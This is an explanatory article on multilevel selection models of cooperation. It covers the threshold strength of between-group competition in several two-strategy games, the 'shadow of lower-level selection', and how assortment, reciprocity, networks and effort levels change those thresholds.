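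Cooney conjectured in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* that every Prisoner's Dilemma converges to its steady state when λ is above the threshold. Cooney and Mori later proved this for any π(x) and G(x) with continuous derivatives, provided that π(x) is positive everywhere and G(1) exceeds G(0). The starting distribution must also have a tail exponent, as defined above, with a positive and finite constant C. In their proof, increasing λ raises the average group payoff, but never above that of an all-cooperator group.

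They also found that when λ exactly equals λ*, cooperation dies out, provided that C is finite and every group with some cooperators has a higher payoff than an all-defector group. The decline can be very slow. From a uniform start with π = 1, G(x) = x and λ = 1, Luo and Mattingly's exact solution gives an average cooperation of 1/t − 1/(e^t − 1) at time t, which is 10% at time 10 and still 1% at time 100.

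The threshold may not depend much on how groups compete. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) models groups that compete in pairs instead of copying themselves at independent rates. The threshold it conjectures also depends on how π(1) compares with a collective advantage of all-cooperator over all-defector groups, here the difference in their chances of beating each other. Simulations and a heuristic calculation support the conjecture, but the paper does not prove it.

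### Which Prisoner's Dilemmas are easiest for cooperators?

In the donation game π(1) = c and G(1) − G(0) = b − c, so λ* = θc/(b − c). Cooperation survives if λ(b − c) > θc. Dividing by λc and adding 1 to both sides gives

b/c > 1 + θ/λ

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold is λ* = 1/2. At λ = 1, as in the earlier example with a uniform start, half of all individuals cooperate. At λ = 2, three quarters do. If b is 1.1, with c and θ unchanged, λ must exceed 10 for cooperation to survive. With b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 1, cooperation survives only if θ is below 2.

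For any Prisoner's Dilemma, π(1) = T − R and G(1) − G(0) = R − P, so

λ* = θ(T − R) / (R − P)

The game with T = 4.5, R = 2.5, P = 2 and S = 1 has a threshold of λ* = 4θ, eight times that of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. In the first game, a lone defector gains 2, while a group gains only 0.5 by changing from full defection to full cooperation. The high payoff of groups with 75% cooperators does not lower the threshold.

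The formula for λ* does not include S, the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector, so λ* can be low even in games where a few cooperators make a group worse off. Cooney's *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics* includes Prisoner's Dilemmas of this type. One with T = 4, R = 3.5, P = 2 and S = −1 has the group payoff G(x) = 2 − x + 2.5x². An all-defector group has a payoff of 2, while a group with 20% cooperators has only 1.9, and a group needs more than 40% cooperators to exceed 2. Yet λ* is only θ/3, lower than in the donation game, because groups close to full cooperation do very well and their defectors gain little.

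### When θ does not exist

Some starting distributions have no tail exponent, because the share of groups with a cooperator fraction of at least 1 − ε may alternate between two powers of ε, however small ε becomes. Suppose, for example, that groups exist only at defector fractions of 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and so on, each the square of the one before, in numbers proportional to those fractions. The share is then of order ε when ε equals one of these fractions, and of order ε² when ε is just below one.

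Cooney and Mori handle such cases with two exponents, which here are 1 and 2. The threshold for λ is θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)], with the smaller exponent in place of θ. If λ is below the threshold, defectors take over. If λ is above it, the average fraction of cooperators never stays below some fixed positive level for good, which ecologists call weak persistence. This does not mean that the population settles down, and they conclude that it cannot converge to a steady state with both types present if the two exponents differ.

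The example shows how weak this persistence can be. With π = 1, G(x) = x and λ = 1.5, average cooperation is

- 6% at time 12
- 71% at time 17
- 0.2% at time 25
- 86% at time 35
- about two in a million at time 50
- 98% at time 70

Each cluster of groups produces a rise and collapse in cooperation like the one that started at 99.9%, and then the next, purer cluster produces another. The gap between rises doubles each time. A real population would probably lose its last cooperators during one of these gaps.

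### Hawk-Dove, Stag Hunt and Prisoners' Delight

In three other two-strategy games, a group of cooperators still has a higher payoff than a group of defectors, but defectors do not always do better within a group.

In the Hawk-Dove game, hawks (the defectors) fight for a resource and doves (the cooperators) give way, but two hawks injure each other. The payoffs rank T > R > S > P, so mutual defection is the worst outcome. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, the defector's advantage in a group with a fraction x of cooperators is π(x) = 2x − 1. This is negative when fewer than half the group cooperates and positive when more than half does, so selection within groups leads every mixed group to 50% cooperators.

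Cooperation therefore survives without any competition between groups, and the question is whether such competition can raise it above 50%. The growth-rate argument still works, except that the groups that have lost their extra cooperators now multiply at λG(1/2) instead of λG(0). Cooney and Mori's threshold becomes

λ* = θ(T − R) / [R − G(x_eq)]

where x_eq is the mix to which selection within groups leads. Here the group payoff is G(x) = 1 + 4x − 2x², so G(1/2) = 2.5 and λ* = θ × 1/0.5 = 2θ. Below this value every group ends up at 50%. Above it the population settles into a distribution of groups between 50% and 100%, and average cooperation is higher than selection within groups would produce.

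Lowering the temptation to defect helps less here than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If T falls from 4 to 3.1, the temptation T − R falls from 1 to 0.1, but λ* falls only from 2θ to 1.1θ. This is because the mix inside groups is already 91% cooperators at T = 3.1, so groups have little to gain from full cooperation.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The payoffs rank R > T > P > S, so each hunter does best by doing what the other does. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the defector's advantage in a group with a fraction x of cooperators is π(x) = 1 − 2x. Groups that start above the coordination point, here 50% cooperators, move to full cooperation, and groups that start below it move to full defection.

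Groups above the coordination point eventually multiply at rate λG(1) = 4λ, and those below it at λG(0) = 2λ. Any positive λ is enough for cooperators to take over the population if some groups start above that point. θ is irrelevant because groups near full cooperation no longer lose their cooperators. The takeover may take a long time, though. If one group in a million starts above 50% and λ = 0.01, the all-cooperator groups need about 700 units of time to become as numerous as the others. If no group starts above 50%, every group moves to full defection and competition between groups cannot prevent it.

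In the fourth game, the Prisoners' Delight, the payoffs rank R > T > S > P and cooperators do better than defectors in every mixed group. Selection within groups cannot change a group that has no cooperators, so that group stays all defectors until competition between groups replaces it with a copy of a better one. If λ is positive and the population includes any cooperators, it moves to full cooperation.

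| Game | Ranking of payoffs | Where selection within groups leads | When competition between groups raises cooperation in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | All defectors | λ > θ(T − R)/(R − P) |
| Hawk-Dove | T > R > S > P | A stable mix, x_eq | λ > θ(T − R)/[R − G(x_eq)] |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | All cooperators or all defectors, depending on the start | Any λ > 0, if some groups start above the coordination point |
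| Prisoners' Delight | R > T > S > P | All cooperators, if there are any | Any λ > 0, if any group has cooperators |

### Could anyone measure θ?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Hawk-Dove game, the long-run outcome depends on how many groups are arbitrarily close to full cooperation, and it is hard to see how a biologist could measure this. Suppose the groups in one population are spread evenly from 0 to 100% cooperators, and those in another from 0 to 99.9%. Only one group in a thousand differs, so a biologist who sampled 200 groups from the first population would have an 82% chance of finding none above 99.9%, and could not then tell it from the second. But with π = 1, G(x) = x and λ = 4, average cooperation approaches 75% in the first population and falls to zero in the second. For real groups, "arbitrarily close" also has no literal meaning, since a group of 100 cannot have between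 99% and 100% cooperators.

The objection is right about the distant future but weaker over shorter periods. The average fraction of cooperators in the two populations changes as follows.

| Time | Groups up to 100% | Groups up to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 72% |
| 5 | 75% | 65% |
| 7 | 75% | 36% |
| 10 | 75% | 3% |

At time t the outcome depends mainly on the starting groups whose defector fraction was larger than about e^(−π(1)t), which is 5% at time 3 and 0.7% at time 5. Groups with fewer defectors have not yet had time to make a difference. So if a biologist counts the groups with more than 90%, 95% and 99% cooperators and their share shrinks roughly like ε^θ, the formula with that θ should be a reasonable guide for the next few units of time. It cannot be used to predict whether cooperation will last forever. Games can be compared without knowing θ, since for the same starting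 population the threshold in the game with T = 4.5 is eight times that in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, whatever θ is.

θ is harder to account for, and it depends on how groups form. If very large groups form by drawing individuals at random from one pool, they all have almost the same composition, none is near full cooperation, and cooperation dies out at any λ. If instead each group starts with two individuals drawn at random from a pool with 50% cooperators, then grows very large without mixing, a quarter of the groups have no defectors, so θ is 0 and cooperation takes over at any positive λ. The all-docile haystacks in Maynard Smith's model would also take over if haystacks copied themselves whole instead of emptying and mixing every season.

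An intermediate θ requires some process that spreads groups smoothly all the way up to full cooperation. The two-level equation contains no such process. The starting distribution is an input, and its θ never changes. Migration, mutation and, in finite groups, chance births would all change the distribution near full cooperation.

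## Why can strong competition between groups miss the best mix?

In the donation game, an all-cooperator group has the highest payoff, and average cooperation approaches 100% as λ grows. Strong competition between groups can therefore bring the population as close to its best state as one likes. In some other games, the best group includes a few defectors. The population's long-run payoff then stays below that group's payoff however large λ is, and as λ grows without limit, the population approaches a mix with too few cooperators. Cooney, Levin, Mori and Plotkin call this the shadow of lower-level selection in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*.

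### When a mixed group does best

Take an all-cooperator group and replace one member with a defector. Each meeting between that individual and another member used to bring the two of them 2R in total, and now it brings T + S. The group's average payoff therefore rises if

2R < T + S

A Prisoner's Dilemma that meets this condition has its highest group payoff at the composition

x* = (S + T − 2P) / [2(S + T − R − P)]

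The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with S = 1, P = 2, R = 2.5 and T = 4.5 meets this condition, since 2R = 5 is less than S + T = 5.5. It is a donation game in which everyone starts with 2 and a cooperator pays 1 to give its partner 2.5. Two cooperators would each end up with 3.5 if these amounts simply added up, but they get only 2.5 because some of the help is wasted, as when two housemates both cook dinner for two. The group payoff, G(x) = 2 + 1.5x − x², peaks at 2.5625 with 75% cooperators, compared with 2.5 for an all-cooperator group.

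In yeast, for example, some strains secrete invertase, an enzyme that breaks sucrose into glucose and fructose. Nearly all of the glucose diffuses away to other cells, including cells of strains that make no invertase. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, first grew both types without sucrose, where the enzyme is useless. Non-producers were 4% fitter, which shows that making invertase in itself lowers fitness. On sucrose, pure cultures of producers grew about 20% faster than pure cultures of non-producers. The researchers then grew mixtures on sucrose until the sugar ran out and counted the cells. Some mixtures yielded more cells than producers alone.

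Two likely reasons are that yeast cells surrounded by plenty of glucose turn it into growth inefficiently, and that producers adjust their output to the local glucose level, regardless of how much sucrose is left. However, according to *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, producers keep about 1% of the glucose they release. That is enough for them to outgrow non-producers when producers are rare, so the two types coexist in the laboratory. The interaction is therefore closer to a Hawk-Dove game than to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

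### The long-run average payoff

The growth-rate argument behind the threshold λ* also gives the average payoff. Without replacement, the number of groups with at least half cooperators grows at the rate λG(1) − θπ(1). Replacement lowers this rate by λ times the average group payoff Ḡ, and in a steady state the share of these groups stays constant, so

λG(1) − θπ(1) − λḠ = 0

and therefore

Ḡ = G(1) − θπ(1)/λ

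Since λ* = θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)], this is the same as

Ḡ = (λ*/λ) G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ) G(1)

for any λ above λ*. Below the threshold, the average is simply G(0). (The preprint of *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* prints the first fraction upside down.)

The average payoff Ḡ is thus a weighted average of the payoffs of an all-defector group and an all-cooperator group. At λ = λ* all the weight is on the all-defector group. The weight on the all-cooperator group approaches 1 as λ grows, so Ḡ approaches G(1) but never passes it. The payoff of the best group, G(x*), does not appear in the formula.

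The threshold in the worked game is λ* = 4θ, or 12 if the starting population has θ = 3. The steady-state density, which *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* gives for a family of games that includes this one, is

f(x) proportional to x^(λ/2 − 7) × (1 − x)² × (1 + x)^(2 − 3λ/2)

The table shows what follows from it.

| λ | Average payoff | Average cooperation | Most common composition |
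|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or less | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | 2.25 | 20% | 16% |
| 48 | 2.375 | 33% | 30% |
| 120 | 2.45 | 42% | 41% |
| 1,200 | 2.495 | 49% | 49% |
| Without limit | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |

Doubling λ halves the remaining gap between the average payoff and 2.5. At λ = 24, groups with 50% cooperators are about a hundred times as common as groups with 75%, even though groups with 75% have the highest payoff. A population with θ = 3 may even start with a higher average payoff than it ends with. If the starting density is 3(1 − x)², average cooperation is 25% and the average payoff is 2.275, and competition at twice the threshold strength is not enough to maintain that payoff.

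(Readers who compare these numbers with the graphs in Cooney and Mori should know that the caption there swaps the two values of R. The game whose best mix is 75% is the one with R = 2.5.)

### Why the best groups cannot keep their lead

A group with 75% cooperators makes copies faster than any other, but the group and its copies keep losing cooperators. In the worked game, a group falls from 80% to 70% cooperators in about 0.3 units of time. At a late time, all mixed groups, including those with 75% cooperators, descend from groups that were nearly all cooperators. Those ancestors multiplied at the rate of an all-cooperator group, and their descendants multiplied faster only briefly, as they recently passed through the better mixes.

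One can work out how large this boost is. Call a group together with its ancestors a line, and add up the line's payoff over time. Compared with a line that always gets G(1), the most that a line can gain is

K = ∫ [G(x) − G(1)] / [x(1 − x)π(x)] dx

where the integral covers the compositions whose payoff is above G(1). The denominator is the speed at which a group moves through each composition, so dividing by it gives the time the group spends there. In the worked game these compositions lie between 50% and 100%. The integral is ln 2 − 1.5 ln 1.5, or about 0.085.

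At λ = 24 this gain multiplies a line's number of copies by e^(24 × 0.085), or about 7.7. A line can gain this factor only once, on its way down, so a line that has lasted for ten units of time gets no more from it than one that has lasted for five.

The proof that the average payoff stays below the ceiling uses the same integral. By time t no line can have collected more than G(1)t + K. Between-group selection multiplies each line's share of the population by e to the power of λ times the difference between the payoff the line has collected and the payoff that the average group has collected. If the population's average had collected more than G(1)t + K, this factor would be below 1 for every line. All shares would have shrunk, yet they must still add up to 1. Hence

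∫₀ᵗ Ḡ(s) ds ≤ G(1)t + K

Dividing by t shows that the average payoff over a long period cannot exceed G(1) by more than K/t. The supplement to *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* proves the long-run result in essentially this way.

The limit applies to averages over time, so a population's average payoff can exceed G(1) for a while. In the worked game, for example, the average payoff is 2.5625 at time 0 if every group starts with 75% cooperators. But a population could hold that payoff for at most 0.085/0.0625, or about 1.4 units of time, whatever the value of λ.

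### Where the groups gather

The same reasoning predicts the mix that the population approaches when λ is very large. Nearly all groups at time t then belong to the lines that have collected the most payoff so far. Suppose such a line started at x₀ and has now fallen to x. If it had started slightly above x₀, it would have spent a little more time near x₀ and a little less near x. It would have collected more payoff that way if G(x₀) were higher than G(x), or by starting slightly below x₀ if G(x₀) were lower. So the most successful line has the same payoff now as at its start.

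In the worked game, G(x) is a parabola that peaks at 75%, so a line's start and end are equally far from 75%. If the starting population includes groups of every composition and λ is very large, nearly all groups have close to 75% cooperators at first. After one unit of time they have about 60%, and their lines started at 90%. After two units they have 52%, and their lines started near 98%. As time passes, the start approaches 100% and the end approaches 50%, where a group has the same payoff as an all-cooperator group.

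For any two-player game with 2R < T + S, the composition that mirrors full cooperation on the other side of x* is

x* − (1 − x*) = 2x* − 1

and this is the limiting mix. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* derives it by finding the peak of the steady-state density and letting λ grow, for θ of at least 1. One of its examples has a best mix of 80%, and most of the groups in it still have no more than 60% cooperators at λ = 300. Cooney and Mori proved the general version, in which the steady states gather only at compositions where G(x) = G(1).

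The table shows by how much the population can miss the best mix. All the games have S = 1, P = 2 and T = R + 2, and the thresholds are for θ = 3.

| R | Best mix | Payoff of the best mix | Limiting mix | Limiting payoff | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3 | 100% | 3 | 6 |
| 2.8 | 90% | 2.81 | 80% | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 2.5 | 75% | 2.56 | 50% | 2.5 | 12 |
| 2.2 | 60% | 2.36 | 20% | 2.2 | 30 |
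| 2.02 | 51% | 2.26 | 2% | 2.02 | 300 |

If the best mix is 90% cooperators, the shadow has little effect on payoff. The limiting population has 10 percentage points fewer cooperators than the best mix, but its payoff is only 0.01 lower. If the best mix is 51%, cooperators nearly vanish. Even as λ grows without limit, groups miss a share of the possible gain over full defection equal to ((1 − x*)/x*)². This share is about 1% for a best mix of 90%, 11% for 75%, 44% for 60% and 92% for 51%.

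At R = 2 the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection give the same payoff. Groups with an even mix would have a payoff of 2.25, while all-cooperator and all-defector groups both get 2. Competition between groups therefore favours the even mix, but no value of λ can sustain cooperation if the starting population has a positive θ. Groups made up almost entirely of cooperators would have to keep renewing the mix, and they have no advantage over groups of defectors.

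At smaller values of λ, the population can have too many cooperators, although the abstract of *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics* says that it always has too few. If θ is far below 1, many groups start close to full cooperation, and they remain common in the steady state. In the worked game with θ = 0.01 and λ = 1, the steady-state density above, adjusted for this θ, has an average of more than 90% cooperators, above the best mix of 75%. Its average payoff is 2.48, still below the ceiling of 2.5, which holds at every λ. Raising λ further eventually lowers the average share of cooperators to 50%, and a shortage is certain only when λ is large.

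### The same limit in the Hawk-Dove game

In the Hawk-Dove game, the payoff G(x_eq) of the stable mix replaces G(0) in the payoff formula, as it does in the threshold:

Ḡ = (λ*/λ) G(x_eq) + (1 − λ*/λ) G(1)

With T = 5, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, the group payoff is G(x) = 6x − 4x², which peaks at 2.25 with 75% cooperators. The defector's advantage is π(x) = 4x − 1, so selection within groups alone leads to 25% cooperators and a payoff of 1.25. An all-cooperator group gets 2. The threshold is λ* = 3θ/0.75 = 4θ, or 12 if θ is again 3. At λ = 24, the average payoff is 1.625. As λ grows without limit, the average payoff approaches 2, which is still below the peak, and the groups concentrate at 50% cooperators, the other composition with a payoff of 2.

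Competition between groups can double the share of cooperators in this game, from 25% to 50%, and achieve three quarters of the possible gain in payoff. In a Hawk-Dove game, the limiting mix is always more cooperative than x_eq, because G(1) is higher than G(x_eq) whenever R is higher than S.

Yeast may not meet that last condition. MacLean and colleagues estimated from competition experiments that producers would settle at about 38% of the cells in well-mixed cultures and 46% in poorly mixed ones. Their model predicts that populations at this equilibrium grow better than populations of producers alone, though not as well as the best mix. If the two-level equation described these cultures, then at every λ, groups at the equilibrium would multiply faster than groups made up almost entirely of producers. Competition between cultures would then have no lasting effect on the mix, even though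 a better mix exists.

### What the limit depends on

Cooney and Mori proved that the ceiling also holds for starting populations without a tail exponent. The average payoff over time may then never settle, but its upper long-run limit is the larger of G(1) − θπ(1)/λ and G(0), with θ replaced by the smaller of the two exponents. The lower limit has the same formula with the larger exponent. In the earlier example with exponents of 1 and 2, π = 1, G(x) = x and λ = 1.5, the time average keeps swinging between 0 and 1/3.

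The proof needs the same conditions on G(x) and π(x) as the proof of convergence to a steady state. Continuity matters most near full cooperation. If a single defector raised its group's payoff by 0.1, however large the group, nearly pure groups would do better than all-cooperator groups for as long as they stayed nearly pure. K would then be infinite, and the population's average payoff could exceed G(1). Assuming such a jump would require a good biological reason.

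The formula 2x* − 1 applies less generally than the ceiling, because it depends on the parabola that two-player games produce. If the group payoff were 2 + 1.5x − x⁴, the best mix would be 72% cooperators and the ceiling would still be 2.5, but the groups would gather at 34% instead of the 44% that the formula gives.

A critic would probably say that the most important question is whether groups can regain cooperators. In the two-level equation a mixed Prisoner's Dilemma group never does, so every line of groups passes through the best mix and cannot stay there. If groups split at random or chance births sometimes increased the number of cooperators, some lines could stay near 75% by replacing the cooperators they lose. Their growth rate could then approach λG(x*) instead of λG(1), and the ceiling would no longer follow from the argument above. How far real groups could exceed the ceiling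 depends on how often they regain cooperators compared with how quickly selection removes them.

The limit also describes the population in the distant future. Even at a very large λ, mixed groups lose cooperators, but slowly compared with the rate at which groups replace each other. If w_I is 0.001, the 1.4 units of time for which a population could hold the best payoff correspond to about 1,400 births per individual. A researcher who followed such a population for a few hundred generations might find it near the best mix and see no sign of the shadow.

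*Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* finds a similar limit when groups compete in pairs. Even with unlimited competition, the population does no better than an all-cooperator group. Changing how individuals interact inside groups is more promising. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) examines whether full cooperation can become the best mix, removing the shadow of lower-level selection, when cooperators meet each other more often or withhold help from defectors.

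## Which arrangements inside groups help cooperation?

A change in how group members deal with each other helps cooperation if it lowers the threshold λ* = θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)]. It can do this by lowering π(1), a rare defector's advantage among cooperators, or by raising G(1) − G(0), a group's gain from full cooperation.

Some changes both lower π(1) and raise the group's gain. Suppose that two cooperators who meet each get an extra payoff d because their efforts reinforce each other. In the donation game, this lowers π(1) from c to c − d and raises the group's gain from b − c to b − c + d. With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.5θ to 0.2θ.

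Most arrangements that biologists have studied don't change the payoffs of all-cooperator and all-defector groups, and affect cooperation only through π(1). For several of them, *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* gives the minimum b/c ratio at which cooperation survives in the donation game.

### Meeting one's own type

In a model that goes back to the biologist Alan Grafen, individuals meet someone of their own type with probability r and a random group member otherwise. Biologists call this assortment. In a group made up almost entirely of cooperators, cooperators still get b − c per meeting. A rare defector now meets a cooperator only in a fraction 1 − r of its meetings, and gets nothing from the others. Its advantage is

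π(1) = (1 − r)b − (b − c) = c − rb

The group's gain from full cooperation is still b − c, so cooperation survives if

λ(b − c) > θ(c − rb)

Collecting the terms in b on one side gives b(λ + θr) > c(λ + θ), or

b/c > (λ + θ)/(λ + θr)

With θ = λ = 1 and r = 1/2, cooperation requires b/c above 1.33 when assortment and competition between groups operate together. Competition between groups alone requires b/c above 1 + θ/λ = 2. Assortment alone requires c − rb to be negative, so b/c must exceed 1/r, which is also 2.

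In a donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 1, assortment at r = 1/2 and between-group selection at λ = 1 sustain cooperation together, though neither does so alone. Assortment cuts a rare defector's advantage from 1 to 0.25, which lowers the threshold λ* from 2 to 0.5. Half of all individuals then cooperate in the long run.

An r of 1/2 is a strong assumption, though. Even in a group with 99% cooperators, a defector would have to meet another defector about half the time. That can happen if families stay together inside the group, which is why r is closely tied to relatedness.

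### Sympathy and reciprocity

Individuals may also act as if their partner's payoff mattered to them. Game theorists call this other-regarding preference, and they often use it as another stand-in for relatedness. An individual's effective payoff is then a weighted average, with weight 1/(1 + F) on its own payoff and F/(1 + F) on its partner's, where F runs from 0 (indifference) to 1 (equal concern). A rare defector among cooperators gets b while its partner gets −c, so its advantage is

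π(1) = (b − Fc)/(1 + F) − (b − c) = (c − Fb)/(1 + F)

The numerator is the same as for assortment, with F in place of r. Dividing by 1 + F makes this arrangement slightly more helpful than assortment, because averaging two payoffs shrinks the differences between group members and so slows selection inside the group. The group payoff does not change, since the weighting only moves payoff from one partner to the other.

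Reciprocity works by withholding help from defectors. In a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, with probability q a cooperator recognises a defector by its reputation and refuses to help. A rare defector gets b from a fraction 1 − q of the cooperators it meets, so π(1) = c − qb, as with assortment.

The two arrangements differ in groups with many defectors. With reputation, a cooperator who fails to recognise a defector still loses c, so defectors keep an advantage of (1 − q)c over rare cooperators however high b is. In a single group, reputation can therefore maintain cooperation that is already common but cannot establish it when cooperators are rare. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2, cooperators spread only if they already make up more than half of the group. Reputation has turned the game within groups into a Stag Hunt, so any positive λ is enough for cooperation to take over if some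 groups start with more than 50% cooperators.

Two individuals may also meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each meeting they meet again with probability δ, and that cooperators stop helping a partner who has defected. A defector gets b once and nothing after that. A pair has 1/(1 − δ) meetings on average, so the defector's payoff per meeting is (1 − δ)b, and its advantage is c − δb.

| Arrangement | One group alone: b/c above | With competition between groups: b/c above | Value at θ = λ = 1 and a parameter of 1/2 |
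|---|---|---|---|
| None | No value is enough | 1 + θ/λ | 2 |
| Assortment, r | 1/r | (λ + θ)/(λ + θr) | 1.33 |
| Other-regarding preference, F | 1/F | [(1 + F)λ + θ]/[(1 + F)λ + θF] | 1.25 |
| Reputation, q | 1/q | (λ + θ)/(λ + θq) | 1.33 |
| Repeated meetings, δ | 1/δ | (λ + θ)/(λ + θδ) | 1.33 |

(For repeated meetings, *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* prints a stricter rule, 1 + (1 − δ)θ/[(1 − δ)λ + δθ], which would give 1.5 in the last column. That rule results from adding up individual payoffs over all meetings while counting group payoffs per meeting. Treating both in the same way gives the rule in the table.)

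The rule for repeated meetings allows only two strategies, unconditional defection and a reciprocity that never makes mistakes. Charles Efferson and colleagues model a wider range and find that repeated meetings alone do not protect cooperation, because strategies they call ambiguous reciprocity erode it. Adding competition between groups can stabilise cooperation. The strategies that evolve often reciprocate cooperatively with members of their own group and uncooperatively with outsiders, and participants in a one-shot experiment in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way. The experiment is consistent with a history in which repeated meetings and group competition acted together, though many other histories could presumably have left people favouring their own group.

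### Networks

The arrangements so far always help, and more of them is better. Networks are less simple. Suppose that each member of a very large group interacts only with k neighbours, and that offspring settle next to their parents. Cooperators then tend to have cooperators as neighbours. Whether this helps them depends on how places in the network change hands, and modellers use three rules:

- Death-birth: a random member dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with better chances for those with higher payoffs.
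- Imitation: a random member either keeps its type or copies a neighbour, again depending on payoffs.
- Birth-death: members with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent.

| Rule | One group alone: b/c above | With competition between groups: b/c above | Value at θ = λ = 1 and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | k | 1 + k(k − 1)θ/[(k + 1)(k − 2)λ + kθ] | 1.86 |
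| Imitation | k + 2 | 1 + k(k + 1)θ/[(k + 3)(k − 2)λ + kθ] | 2.33 |
| Birth-death | No value is enough | 1 + kθ/[(k − 2)λ] | 4 |

Without a network the value is 2, so at these settings having three neighbours helps cooperation under death-birth and hurts it under the other two rules. Birth-death always hurts cooperation because it raises a rare defector's advantage from c to kc/(k − 2), which is 3c when k = 3.

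Under death-birth, a network helps only if k exceeds 2λ/θ. The reason lies in a formula by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Nowak, who showed that a large network acts like a well-mixed group with altered payoffs. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator's payoff rises by m and the defector's falls by m, where

m = [(k + 1)(b − c) − (b + c)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

The b − c term comes from clustering, since a cooperator among cooperators gets b − c more than a defector among defectors. The b + c term comes from places where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, because there the defector gets b and the cooperator gets −c. On the network, a rare defector's advantage is c − m, so the network helps cooperators only if m is positive, which means b/c > 1 + 2/k.

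Without a network, cooperation is at the threshold of survival when b/c = 1 + θ/λ. In games at this threshold, the network helps if k > 2λ/θ. When groups compete strongly, cooperation can survive even if b is only slightly larger than c. Clusters of cooperators then gain very little, while a defector's lead over a neighbouring cooperator is still close to 2c.

With θ = 1 and k = 3, the network helps cooperation at λ = 1, where it lowers the required b/c from 2 to 1.86, but hurts it at λ = 5, where it raises the required ratio from 1.2 to 1.26. For example, a game with b = 1.25 and c = 1 has a threshold of λ* = 4 in well-mixed groups and 5.25 with three neighbours, so introducing the network at λ = 5 would eliminate cooperation.

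| Neighbours, k | One group alone | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.857 | 1.261 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.857 | 1.222 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.918 | 1.200 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.955 | 1.199 |
| No network | No value is enough | 2 | 1.2 |

In a single group, fewer neighbours are always better for cooperation. With competition between groups, an intermediate number can be best, as *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* emphasises. At λ = 5, however, the best choice, 19 or 20 neighbours, lowers the required ratio by only about 0.001. The harm from very small neighbourhoods is larger and probably matters more.

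### How hard should cooperators work?

So far, cooperating has meant one fixed act. In a model with continuous effort, an individual with effort e whose partner has effort ẽ gets a payoff of ẽ(a − e), where a is a constant. This payoff rises with the partner's effort and falls with the individual's own. The group payoff is ē(a − ē), where ē is the group's average effort, so it peaks at ē = a/2. In a single group, selection would reduce effort towards zero.

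Now let cooperators make effort e_C and defectors a lower effort e_D. A rare defector's advantage is e_C(e_C − e_D), and a group gains (e_C − e_D)(a − e_C − e_D) by going from full defection to full cooperation. The factor e_C − e_D cancels, leaving

λ* = θe_C/(a − e_C − e_D)

Higher effort by cooperators makes an all-cooperator group better off, up to a/2, but it also raises the threshold. The long-run average payoff above the threshold is G(1) − θπ(1)/λ, which here is

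Ḡ = e_C[a + (θ/λ)e_D − (1 + θ/λ)e_C]

This is highest at e_C = (λa + θe_D)/[2(λ + θ)], which is always below a/2. Economists call the best outcome available when a constraint rules out the ideal one "second best", and here the constraint is selection inside groups. With a = 10, e_D = 0 and θ = 1, the ideal effort is 5 and the second-best effort depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Second-best effort | Long-run payoff at that effort | Long-run payoff if cooperators make effort 5 |
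|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| Without limit | 5 | 25 | 25 |

At λ = 1, cooperators disappear if they make the ideal effort, but they survive if they make half that effort, and the population then gets half of the ideal payoff.

Cooperators can also work too hard for their group. If cooperators exert effort e_C = 8 and defectors e_D = 0, an all-cooperator group gets 8 × 2 = 16, while a group with 62.5% cooperators has an average effort of 5 and gets 25. A mixed group therefore does best, but the population's long-run payoff cannot exceed the all-cooperator group's 16, an effect called the shadow of lower-level selection.

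The model compares populations in which the two effort levels are fixed in advance. It does not show that selection would lead to the second-best level if effort could evolve, because a third type that made slightly less effort than the cooperators would outcompete them inside every group.

### Which arrangements remove the shadow?

Lowering π(1) brings the long-run payoff closer to its ceiling, G(1), but doesn't raise that ceiling. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4.5, R = 2.5, P = 2 and S = 1, the ceiling is 2.5, which is below the payoff of the best mix, 75% cooperators.

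Assortment lowers the threshold in this game from 4θ to (4 − 5r)θ, making cooperation much easier to sustain. It also changes which group is best. At r = 0.25 the best mix has 83% cooperators and a payoff of 2.52, and from r = 0.5 upwards an all-cooperator group does best, with 2.5. The gap between the best group and the ceiling closes only because the best group's payoff falls. Mixed groups did well because cooperators and defectors met each other, and assortment makes these meetings rarer. Recognising defectors by reputation has the same effect once q reaches a third. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* therefore concludes that neither assortment nor either kind of reciprocity removes the shadow.

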